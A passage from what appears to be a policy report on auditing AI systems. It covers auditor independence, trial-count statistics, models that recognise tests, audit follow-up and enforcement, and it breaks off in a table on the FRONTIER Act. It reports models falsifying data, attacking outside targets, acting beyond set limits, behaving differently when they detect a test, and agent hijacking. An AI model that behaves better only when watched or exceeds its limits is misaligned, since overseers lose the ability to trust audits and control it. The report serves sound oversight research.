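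The AI Evaluator Forum letter also calls for several evaluators at each company, direct communication with the company's board, and funding that remains secure even if evaluators reach unflattering conclusions. It would allow redactions only for limited reasons and for a limited time. Some of the signatories work for evaluators and could benefit from these conditions, which would also make their work easier to check. Using several evaluators is particularly helpful at Anthropic because METR does not share Accenture's commercial ties and could notice something Accenture overlooked.

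### Other ways to choose and pay auditors

Under a pooled system, every developer would pay a compulsory fee, like those that support the PCAOB, into a common fund that would pay the auditors. The fee could depend on revenue or computing power, so that small developers would not pay for the largest companies' audits. Pooling would stop developers from paying their auditors directly, but if each developer still chose its auditor, auditors would compete for developers' approval much as before. If a board of developers controlled the fund, it could also keep fees too low for thorough audits.

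A regulator could therefore assign the auditors as well. It might pick an auditor at random from the qualified organisations, appoint it for three years and allow dismissal only for misconduct. The developer could object to an auditor that advised a competitor, but not to one that had been strict elsewhere. Random selection would also make it harder for the regulator to send a friendly auditor to a company it favours. Picking from all the qualified organisations makes less sense when an audit needs unusual skills, such as knowledge of virology, so the regulator would first have to list suitable auditors for each kind of work.

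Britain's "skilled person" reviews are a model for investigating particular concerns about an AI developer. Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a financial regulator can appoint a reviewer or require a bank to provide a report by someone the regulator has nominated or approved. Either way, the bank pays and the regulator receives the report. An AI regulator with this power could order a review after a series of small incidents, without employing every specialist it might need. The review would be more independent if the regulator appointed the reviewer, since a firm that relies on banks or AI developers for its other work may not want a reputation for being harsh.

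The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, contains part of this model because it would let the Under Secretary order extra assessments. The wording seems broad enough to let the Under Secretary use an IVO that the developer did not choose, though the bill does not settle who would pay. Regular use of this power would amount to a system of back-checks. But the bill makes these checks optional, whereas auditors in Gujarat knew that they faced a one in five chance of a back-check.

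## When does a clean audit report mislead?

Even an honest, independent auditor can clear a system that later does harm. The auditor may have run too few trials, or the model may have detected the test and behaved better than usual. The company may have changed the system since the audit, or readers may think the audit covered more than it did.

### Too few trials

Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot 300 dangerous questions and it refuses them all. This does not prove that it never fails. If the trials are independent and each fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit on p is the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of occurring. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a paper on small medical trials, gives the solution as

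p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than about 30 trials, this is close to 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three. Drug researchers use it to estimate an upper limit for the risk of a side effect that no patient in a clinical trial had.

For 300 trials, the limit is 1%, so a chatbot used ten million times a day under the same conditions could fail up to 100,000 times a day. The true number might be far lower, or even zero, but the auditor can't tell from 300 trials.

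The limit is higher for any group that made up only part of the sample. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety evidence, notes that researchers can apply the rule to each age group or sex separately. If only 30 of the auditor's questions were in Spanish, the limit for Spanish speakers would be about 10%.

The rule also assumes that someone would have noticed every failure. When a study reports that a drug had no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If the auditor marked the chatbot's answers with software that missed half the harmful ones, the limit would double to 2%.

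Rare failures occur in frontier models. The evaluator Apollo Research gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task 10,000 times, and the model falsified data in 17 runs, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). If Apollo had stopped after 300 runs, it would have had about a 60% chance of seeing no falsification.

More trials help, but they soon become expensive. An auditor would need three million trials without a failure to put the upper limit on the failure rate at one in a million. That may be affordable for short questions, but if each trial were a long agent task costing $100, the trials would cost $300 million.

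A larger sample also doesn't help much if it differs from real use. Three hundred rewordings of ten questions are closer to 10 trials than to 300. Ordinary users have longer conversations and give vaguer instructions than testers do, and attackers search for one input that works and then share it.

Small differences in the wording of test instructions can greatly change an audit's results. The UK AI Security Institute put GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity tests where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, the model attacked targets outside the test, such as open-source software projects, in 60 of 499 samples. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. An auditor who used only the more explicit instructions would have reported a failure rate of 0.4% and missed the 12% rate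 that occurred when the instructions did not mention the internet.

Testing models on tasks from real use is a partial remedy. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its employees' use of Codex, its programming tool, and had GPT-6 Astra redo the last step of each in a simulated workspace. An automated monitor flagged 34 serious cases, such as deleting stored data without approval, compared with 73 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The sample is large and fairly realistic, but OpenAI's employees may use Codex quite differently from the public.

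Experts also disagree about how useful it is to sample real use. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that auditors must find ways to sample a model's behavior when it hasn't detected that it is being audited. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that samples of past use don't help anyone anticipate new problems. Auditors therefore still need red teams to look for failures that have not yet happened.

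### Models that recognise tests

In 2025, evaluators tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 would pander to a user's political views. The model replied, "I think you're testing me", according to Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025). The evaluators called the test somewhat clumsy, but models have since become better at recognising tests.

The simplest way to measure whether a model can tell tests from real use is to ask it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models transcripts of tests and real use and asked which were which. The score is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real-use transcript, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each scored higher than their predecessors. A 2025 study with different transcripts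 found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent tasks.

Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American models within a few months, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026).

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted, so evaluators also read its reasoning. Apollo found mentions of being tested in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples, compared with 27.7% of GPT-5.5's at the same reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%. But rates vary between tests. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), which studied how hints about preferred answers influence models, 11 of 15 models showed awareness of being tested less than 5% of the time. Auditors therefore need to measure recognition in each test they use.

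A model can also recognize a test without saying so in its reasoning. Anthropic acknowledges that this sometimes happens with Claude Mythos 5. For a later model, Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), in 43% of audit transcripts the readings linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. However, cheema complains that Anthropic barely estimated whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

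A clean audit report can mislead if the model behaves better when it knows it is being tested, though evidence that models do this is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut its cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line only cut the earlier Fable 5.1's rate from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it tentative, but it suggests that a low cheating rate on an obvious test may not carry over to real work.

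Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite pattern at OpenAI, where all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true purpose changed its success rate substantially, and a false purpose changed the rate in the other direction. For example, a model might treat a test as a measure of persistence and push past a warning that it would obey in real use. Recognising a test can therefore make a model look either more dangerous or safer than it is.

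A model's answers can also depend on who appears to be asking. Krywko reports that Transluce varied the user's identity while keeping the tasks the same. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company.

A model may deliberately score low on a test of dangerous abilities, but a success is still good evidence that it has the ability. A harmful action in a test is also a warning, even if the model treated the scenario as unreal. According to the UK AI Security Institute, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before they took unauthorised actions in real security incidents.

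Good behaviour is harder to interpret when the model often recognises the test. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it measured in GPT-6 Astra were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, partly because the model often recognised the tests and partly because Apollo had only three days for testing. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and answered "Uncertain" on whether it agreed that the model could not hide misaligned goals. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because a model so often said it recognised the test.

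Auditors can sometimes add or remove clues that a situation is a test and see whether the model's behaviour changes. They can also separately analyse the cases in which the model showed no sign of recognising the test. When OpenAI analysed those cases in its replayed tasks, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. That makes it less likely that Astra's better result came only from recognising the simulation, though the model could have recognised it without showing it. Li and colleagues recommend publishing recognition scores beside test results so that readers know which results to treat with caution.

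An auditor can also test protections outside the model, such as a server's block on unauthorised commands. These protections should work whether or not the model detects that it is being tested.

### Changes after the audit

An audit can be accurate when the auditor signs it and out of date a month later. OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Within four weeks, it had added appendices on two related models and on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Someone who had read only the original report would have known little about the risks of such agents. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

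An audit finding can become outdated when a system gains new tools or users, even if the model stays the same. A chatbot that occasionally invents a payment instruction is a nuisance when it can only write text, but it becomes a hazard once it can send money. A product that an auditor tested with programmers may later attract teenagers.

A clean audit report can become misleading when new information emerges about a system, even if the system itself hasn't changed. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Readers of its earlier assessments needed to know that the company had become less certain.

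Brundage and colleagues recommend attaching validity conditions to certificates. A certificate might cover one version of a model, with its biology filter on, for business customers only. If the company opened the model to the public, the certificate would lapse or drop to a lower grade until the auditor had reviewed the change. Certificates could also expire after a fixed time. Aviation already has similar rules, under which a company must apply to amend its approval if it changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements.

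Deciding which changes should trigger a review is difficult. AI companies update their systems too often for an auditor to review every update, but a company that could decide which updates were minor would be tempted to call most of them minor. AI auditors have not agreed on how large a change in a model's abilities should count, unlike financial auditors, who have thresholds for errors large enough to matter. Brundage and colleagues suggest that companies tell auditors about planned changes in advance, which would at least give auditors a chance to disagree.

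Brundage and colleagues would accept a review once or twice a year for things that change slowly, with extra reviews after events such as a release. By that standard, the yearly audits in Illinois are more adequate than they sound, because they mainly check whether a company follows its safety framework, which should change more slowly than its models. A yearly test of the models themselves would miss many releases.

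Auditors could use continuous monitoring to catch the fastest changes. Software could check every day that customers were still getting the version and filters the auditor had tested, and could send the model the same 300 dangerous questions. If the failure rate rose from zero to 1%, the auditor would have a 95% chance of seeing a failure on the first day. If it rose only to 0.1%, the chance would be 26%, so the auditor might have to wait more than a week to see one. But such monitoring can detect only problems that someone has thought to measure, and a model could learn to recognise questions that arrive every day.

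### Reading too much into a report

Financial auditors have long struggled with the "expectations gap", the difference between what the public thinks an audit guarantees and what auditors undertake to do. The cleanest result of a financial audit is an unqualified opinion. BTW Media explains in an article on the German payments company Wirecard that this opinion means the auditor has reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement, but not that the auditor inspected every transaction.

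The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in ‘dynamite’ report* says that Wirecard received unqualified audit opinions from the accounting firm EY for almost a decade. Wirecard's accounts showed half its revenue and all its profits coming from a business that relied on partners in Asia. In June 2020, EY refused to sign the 2019 accounts because it could not find enough evidence for €1.9 billion in cash, about a quarter of the balance sheet. South China Morning Post's *German payments firm Wirecard shares plunge as auditor finds US$2.1 billion missing* reports that Wirecard's shares fell 60% that day. The company soon became insolvent, and its administrator found that the Asian business had probably never existed.

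The expectations gap is only part of the explanation, because EY's work also seems to have been poor. EY blamed "an elaborate and sophisticated fraud", according to PYMNTS's *Wirecard Saga Reignites Debate Over Auditors’ Role In Combatting Fraud*. But an investigator for the German parliament found serious shortcomings in EY's audits for 2014 to 2016, and Germany's audit regulator later called EY's opinions "objectively inaccurate". EY did not challenge the regulator's decision in court but said this did not mean it agreed, PYMNTS reports.

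Auditors can be easy to deceive about cash. A former auditor told Fortune (2020) that auditors who write to a bank to confirm a balance too often use contact details supplied by the client. An AI auditor who tests only the models on a list supplied by the developer makes the same mistake. Readers need to know which facts the auditor checked and which came from the company, and assurance levels are meant to show this.

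A company can also use an audit as publicity. Less than a month before EY refused to sign, Wirecard told investors that it expected an "unqualified audit opinion", according to Bloomberg's *Wirecard and Germany Both Shot the Messenger*. An AI developer could advertise its model as "independently audited" when the auditor had checked only that staff followed the company's own rules. The statement would be true, but many customers would take it to mean the model was safe.

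A company can publish an evaluator's doubts but give them less prominence than its own conclusions. OpenAI states near the top of its GPT-6 Astra report that the model is better aligned than its predecessor, while Apollo's warning that its own results were not substantial evidence appears much further down. However, OpenAI also mentions the problem of test recognition in the opening, and six days after publication it added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in all settings.

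The usual reply is that auditors can prevent many misunderstandings by writing plain reports that state the assurance level, what they left out and any reservations. Brundage and colleagues add that the auditor should confirm that any summary the company publishes is fair. This would help careful readers and make misleading advertisements easier to expose.

However, they do not test whether people misread graded reports less often. Grades could cause a new misunderstanding, because an assurance level measures how thorough an audit was, not how safe the system is. A developer could truthfully advertise that it had undergone a level 3 audit even if that audit concluded that it was dangerously careless. Before any law fixes the format, researchers could cheaply test different wordings by showing people several versions of the same report and asking what the auditor had found.

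## Do audit findings lead to fixes?

For an audit finding to make people safer, the organisation has to accept it and make a change, someone independent has to verify that the change works, and the change has to reduce the harm people suffer. Auditors of AI systems usually report acceptance, because they can count it within weeks, but they almost never measure harm.

An organization may agree to a recommendation and never carry it out, or carry it out and later reverse it. British police leaders, for example, raised the match threshold of their biased face-matching algorithm and reversed the decision a month later. Even a fix that works may not help anyone. If a company corrects a biased hiring tool, applicants are no better off if recruiters had always ignored its scores.

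### Audits by public bodies

The UK's data protection regulator had the highest acceptance rate, for its audits of companies that make AI recruitment tools between August 2023 and May 2024. Its own staff carried out the audits, with the companies' consent. They found tools that let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and others that guessed people's gender and ethnicity, sometimes from just a name. One company said it kept candidates' profiles for a year, but it restarted the year whenever it updated a profile, so it kept most of them indefinitely.

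The ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) reports that the auditors made 296 recommendations, of which the companies accepted 97% and partly accepted the rest. The auditors later went back to certain companies that still had serious problems, reviewed the evidence and confirmed that they had worked towards carrying out the recommendations. This is stronger evidence of fixes than acceptance alone, but it doesn't show that the companies finished the work. According to ITPro's *AI recruitment tools are still a privacy nightmare*, one developer told reporters that it was adding information about AI to its privacy policies and evaluating its steps to reduce bias.

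The audits were also voluntary, so companies with the most to hide could decline. They did not cover generative AI, such as chatbots that talk to candidates, so they provide little evidence about the newer tools that recruiters have since adopted.

The Netherlands Court of Audit, an independent state body, examined nine government algorithms in 2022 and found that six failed to meet basic requirements. The resulting risks included bias, data leaks, unauthorised access and poor control over an algorithm's performance (*Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022). The minister responsible for digital government soon promised to work with the agencies on the shortcomings and to tell parliament about any further measures before the summer, but it is hard to tell what followed.

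Two years later, the Netherlands Court of Audit surveyed 70 government organisations for *Focus on AI in central government* (2024). They reported 433 AI systems, but had not assessed the risks of more than half and had published only 5% in the government's public register. The survey covered the whole government and did not retest the nine algorithms, so all six failures may have been fixed. But it suggests that few other organisations had applied the lessons of the earlier audit. The court also found that organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low risk.

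Officials can take a warning seriously and still decide against acting on it. In 2020, researchers warned the Dutch justice ministry that Oxrec, an algorithm that estimates whether an offender will commit another crime, used postcodes, which could indirectly lead to ethnic profiling. An official quoted by DutchNews.nl (2026) said that the ministry had taken the warning "very seriously", but that there was enough scientific evidence at the time to treat neighbourhood and income as relevant. Government inspectors have since found errors in the system, the most serious being that it underestimated the risk of reoffending. The researchers had described a different fault, so acting on their warning might not have prevented this one.

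New York is a rarer case because the same auditor later checked whether its recommendations had been implemented. In 2023, the office of state comptroller Tom DiNapoli, which audits public bodies, found that New York City's agencies had "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" to governing their own use of AI, and it made three recommendations. A follow-up report in August 2026 found that the city had only partly implemented each of them, according to Smart Cities Dive.

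After three years, New York City had defined AI, issued preliminary guidance on generative AI, set up a steering committee and begun to assess the risks of its tools, though some of the assessments were voluntary. It still had no complete list of the tools its agencies used and relied on the agencies to report them, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). It also had not yet written requirements for approving tools or procedures for monitoring their accuracy and bias.

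Developers can fix a specific technical flaw much faster. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product launched in 2025 that browses the web and does tasks for its user. The testers combined ordinary software vulnerabilities with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads. Their attack got past the product's protections about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day.

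Someone could easily test that repair by repeating the original attack. If the attack still worked half the time, the chance of it failing ten times in a row would be less than one in a thousand. Testing whether a slightly different attack would succeed is harder. The testers' attack linked several weaknesses together, so OpenAI could have stopped it by repairing only one, leaving the rest for someone else to use.

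Outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had also attacked ChatGPT Agent before its launch. VentureBeat reports that red teams found seven universal exploits, meaning attacks that work on many kinds of request, and that OpenAI's engineers used the findings to write fixes before launch. Both the institute and OpenAI took part voluntarily. The institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes such work as a way to inform governments about AI's risks and to help developers strengthen their systems. Testers who want to help developers have good reason to pass on details that make a repair easier, which an auditor who only grades a company might withhold.

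Stopping an incident does not necessarily fix its cause. On 28 July 2026, the institute noticed unusual data transfers during its own tests and discovered that OpenAI models were acting beyond the limits it had set. It stopped the tests, isolated the machines and contained the activity within about an hour, according to OpenAI. This protected outsiders from those runs but did not change the models.

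### New York's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer that uses an automated tool to choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor examine the tool every year, and must publish a summary of the audit. The employer chooses and pays the auditor.

The main result is the impact ratio, which divides one group's selection rate by that of the most successful group. If a tool selects 50% of men and 45% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.9. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio and gives no guidance on repairing a biased tool. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply with the law, although other laws against discrimination would apply.

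Few employers have published audit reports. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give to applicants. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. Outsiders therefore can't tell an employer that is breaking the law from one that the law doesn't cover, which is the situation the study's title refers to.

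For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent over a year collecting every audit report they could find. By November 2024 they had 44 reports, some posted by the tools' vendors, covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8, a result that one would hope leads to a fix.

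Researchers compared reports from successive years to see whether aud​it findings led to fixes, but could find a matching 2024 report for only 13 of the 25 from 2023. Some of the new reports seemed to use data from the same period as the old ones. The reports often did not identify which version of the tool the auditor had examined, so a better ratio could mean that the vendor had fixed the tool or merely that different people had applied. Some employers posted the new report at the same web address as the old one, which removed the report needed for comparison.

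Missing data made even a single year's results uncertain. Suppose another 20 applicants in the example above had not stated their sex. If all 20 were women whom the tool rejected, it would have selected 45 of 120 women, or 37.5%, and the ratio would be 0.75 instead of 0.9. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that gave enough information. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. If the missing applicants were spread across the groups in the same proportions as applicants whose group was known, 28% of the ratios were below 0.8.

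The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is supposed to enforce the law, but a December 2025 review by the state comptroller's office called its enforcement ineffective. The department had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, but the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same set, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The auditors also made test calls to the city's complaints line, and 75% of them never reached the department, so the small number of complaints is poor evidence that employers were complying.

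Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department agreed to adopt ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Their firm, DCI Consulting, carries out bias audits under the law and could gain business from stricter enforcement. The department promised to route complaints properly, consult the city's technology office and review published audits more carefully. But it declined to commit to a full investigation of the potential violations the comptroller had identified, saying only that it might look at some of them. It cited limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The employers whose audits prompted the criticism may therefore never have to correct them.

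### Europe's audits of online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to tracking whether problems get fixed. Under Article 37, the largest online platforms and search engines must hire an independent auditor at least once a year. The audits cover the recommender systems that choose which posts and videos people see, along with many duties unrelated to AI.

For each duty, the auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the opinion is anything other than "positive", the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timeframe, according to the text quoted in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023). The platform must then explain in a published implementation report how it will act on each recommendation, or why it will not. The first round covered 19 platforms and search engines, and their audit reports came out at the end of 2024, according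 to the DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025).

In its *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025), Google says it has remedied 18 (86%) of the 21 negative findings from EY's audit of 352 obligations across five Google services. EY assessed only the 11 repairs that Google completed during the audit, which cover 52% of the findings. Google reported the other seven itself after the audit period had ended.

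Nine of the 11 checked repairs addressed problems from the previous year's audit, so the yearly audits did lead to fixes, though slowly. Many of the repairs were also modest. EY found that YouTube had not published 24 of its 33 sets of terms in all 24 official EU languages. One was missing in 16 languages, and YouTube published it in all of them in June 2025. The other 23 were each missing in two languages, and YouTube promised to assess them and act "to the extent necessary and appropriate". Missing translations are easy to find and check, but the audit would have been more valuable if it had shown as clearly whether YouTube's recommendations were becoming less harmful.

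Across all platforms, the share of negative opinions fell from 11% in the first round to 6% in the second, while the share of positive opinions rose from 72% to 79%, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). KPMG audits some of the platforms itself, so it has an interest in showing that the system works. The figures also leave out cases in which an auditor reached no conclusion, and four of the 23 platforms in the second round were not in the first.

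Fixes were not always lasting or widespread. Platforms must tell users promptly what they have decided about reported content and how to challenge the decision. In the second round, 43% of the reports contained a negative opinion on this duty, and KPMG saw "limited evidence of durable remediation." By contrast, no negative opinions remained on recommender systems.

A negative audit opinion can also disappear without the company fixing the problem. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that FTI Consulting, the first auditor of the social network X, found that X had not properly analysed how its recommender system, content moderation and advertising affected risks to society. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations, arguing that the European Commission was already investigating its compliance with the same duties and might reach a different conclusion.

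X then replaced FTI with BDO, which followed its industry group's guidance and gave no conclusion on duties under investigation. KPMG's analysis lists no negative opinions on individual duties for X in the second round. At least part of the fall in negative opinions across the platforms therefore came from a change of auditor. In the audit report that X (2025) published, BDO also said it had not examined X's implementation report, so readers have only X's word for any fixes described there.

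Auditors who rely on documents may fail to notice that a fix doesn't work. In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) studied the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and found that the auditors used inconsistent methods and mostly checked policies and controls, not how the algorithms behaved. They cite an earlier study in which TikTok explained 34% of the videos it showed to certain accounts with the words "You commented on similar videos", although those accounts had never commented on anything. An auditor who checked only that TikTok provided explanations would have passed it.

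Solarova and colleagues recommend creating simulated users and watching what the platform does. To check a ban on targeting children with personalised advertising, an auditor could set up accounts for imaginary teenagers with different interests and see whether their advertisements differ. The auditor could run the same accounts again after a fix, but would need to vary the accounts' behaviour because the platform might recognise them.

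Two advocacy groups compared the platforms' own risk reports from 2024 and 2025 and found "no meaningful evolution" in how platforms described and addressed threats to public debate and elections, according to EPD's *The Digital Services Act*. The groups had made recommendations after the first reports, so they were partly judging whether platforms had taken their advice. Still, their conclusion fits Albert's observation that auditors mostly asked for clearer policies and better paperwork.

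### Researchers who audit without permission

The clearest measurements of a fix come from an audit that no government or company commissioned. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested gender-recognition products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The products misclassified women with darker skin far more often than any other group, and the researchers named the companies.

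Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini retested the products with the same photographs in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions by then.

| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error rate, follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |

Raji and Buolamwini also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for darker-skinned women. Both rates were higher than those of the three companies named in the first audit, which suggests that public criticism pushed those three to improve. But the first audit didn't test Amazon's and Kairos's products, so they may have improved too, from an even worse start. The companies also knew what kind of photographs the researchers used and could have tuned their products to that kind.

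These results are now out of date. IBM announced in 2020 that it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire the feature that guessed gender. But the British police algorithm returned false matches far more often for Black people than for white people when the National Physical Laboratory tested it in 2023. That algorithm does a different job and comes from a different company, so its faults do not mean that the earlier repairs failed, but they do suggest that repairs by the companies named in an audit may do little for other companies' customers.

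### How far the evidence goes

The table compares how far each case got. It has no column for reduced harm, because none of the auditors measured it.

| Audit | Who ordered it | Findings accepted | Changes made | Who verified them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK recruitment tools | Regulator, with companies' consent | 97% in full, 3% in part | Work under way at companies that auditors revisited | Regulator, at some companies |
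| Nine Dutch algorithms | Court of Audit | Minister promised action | Unclear | Unclear |
| New York City's own use of AI | State comptroller | Broadly | All three recommendations, in part | State comptroller |
| ChatGPT Agent, after launch | CAISI, with OpenAI's consent | Yes | Yes, according to OpenAI | Unclear |
| New York hiring tools | City law; employer hires auditor | No duty to respond | Unclear | Nobody |
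| Enforcement of New York's hiring law | State comptroller | 10 of 13 in full, one in part | Promised | Nobody yet |
| Google's services | EU law; Google hires auditor | Mostly | 18 of 21 negative findings, according to Google | EY, for 11 |
| X's handling of systemic risks | EU law; X hires auditor | No | No | Nobody |
| Gender-guessing products | Researchers, uninvited | Not measured | New versions at all three companies | Researchers |

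The acceptance rates give every finding equal weight. A recommendation to record a retention period counts as much as one to stop sorting candidates by ethnicity. A company could accept 290 minor recommendations, reject the six that would cost it money, and still report a rate of 98%. Auditors could expose this by grading the severity of each finding before the company responds and publishing a separate acceptance rate for the most serious ones.

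Published cases may also be more favourable than unpublished ones. Brundage and colleagues point out that AI developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use their private information. OpenAI has good reason to publicise a flaw that it fixed in a day, but a developer that took six months to fix a flaw, or chose not to fix it, would have less reason to disclose it. One-day fixes are evidently possible, but nobody outside the companies and the institutes knows how common they are.

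Also, no one knows what would have happened without the audits. Unlike the experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, none of these cases had a randomly chosen comparison group. AI companies update their products constantly, so many faults would disappear anyway. Suppose an audited product's failure rate falls from 10% to 4% over a year, while the rate for similar unaudited products falls from 10% to 6%. The audit might account for two percentage points of the improvement, but a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute all six to it.

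In a sector with many companies, such as recruitment, a regulator could create a comparison group. If it had enough staff to audit only 50 of 200 companies in the first year, it could choose them by lottery and also test a sample of the others' products. There are too few frontier developers for that, but an auditor could randomise findings instead of companies.

A red team can test a repair by withholding some of the attacks it finds until the developer says it has repaired the model. Suppose the team finds 40 ways to make a model give dangerous instructions and reports 20 of them, chosen at random. After the repair, it tries all 40. If the developer has blocked 19 of the reported attacks but only six of the secret ones, it has mostly patched the examples and left the underlying weakness in place. Testing only the reported attacks would have made the repair look 95% successful. The red team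 would have to disclose the secret attacks soon afterwards, and should never withhold one that criminals were likely to find in the meantime.

Measuring harm would take longer, and for some hazards it may be impossible. To test a repair to a hiring tool, researchers could send in applications from equally qualified fictitious candidates before and after the repair and compare how many get an interview. For a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, an attack may be so unlikely in any one year that a year without one is almost no evidence that a repair worked. Governments will have to judge those repairs mainly by how well they withstand new attempts to break them.

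## What makes a company act on an audit?

When an audit finds a fault in an AI system, the developer can repair it, dispute the finding or do nothing. If the repair would cost $20 million and delay a product by a month, some managers would still order it, but others would act only if someone made doing nothing more expensive.

### What a government can do after the report

The easiest way to push a company to act on an audit is to require a written reply by a deadline. The company then has to make someone responsible for deciding what to do, and the next auditor gets a list of promises to check. A company can still reply that it is studying the matter, so the deadline works best when the auditor will soon return and repeat the test.

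To make a company act, a fine has to be large compared with what the company gains by waiting. The FRONTIER Act sets a maximum of $1 million per violation per day for most breaches. The smallest company in its top tier would have revenue of about $4.6 million a day, so the maximum fine would take more than a fifth of it. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in $137 million a day. A full year of fines for one violation would cost it less than three days' revenue, so it might pay rather than postpone a launch. Fines set as a share of revenue, as in the EU, avoid this problem.

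Suspending a model hurts a large company much more than a fine does, but it also hurts every hospital and business that uses the model, so officials will hesitate to suspend one over a moderate fault.

A government is also a customer, and it can refuse to renew a contract until an auditor confirms that the company has fixed the hazard. It can do this for one product without proving that anyone broke the law. The pressure is weak if public contracts are a small part of the company's sales. If a ministry depends on the product, it may renew the contract before the hazard is fixed.

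Insurers can also push a company to fix the problems an audit finds, by charging less once it has fixed them or refusing cover until it does. This works only if the company expects to pay for the harm it causes. In *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, a response to a Californian policy group, Weil, Arnold and Bullock (2025) describe insurance as a complement to clear liability, not a replacement for it, and call it risky to shield developers from liability while the size of the danger is uncertain.

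Insurance is least useful for the largest disasters. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $50 billion in damage, and the developer's policy pays at most $500 million. A $5 million repair that halved the chance would prevent $25 million in expected damage a year but save the insurer only $250,000 in expected payments, so the insurer would have little reason to insist on it.

### The FRONTIER Act's timetable

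The U.S. House of Representatives bill relies mainly on quick replies, repeat assessments and publication. Suppose a licensed IVO finds that a very large developer does not monitor the AI agents it uses in its own research, so an agent could copy the model's weights to an outside server unnoticed. The IVO recommends monitoring every agent and sends its report on 1 March.

| Latest date | What the bill requires | What happens in the example |
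|---|---|---|
| 1 March | IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer together | IVO recommends monitoring every agent |
| 15 March | Developer tells the IVO what it has done or intends to do | Developer plans to monitor half the agents by autumn |
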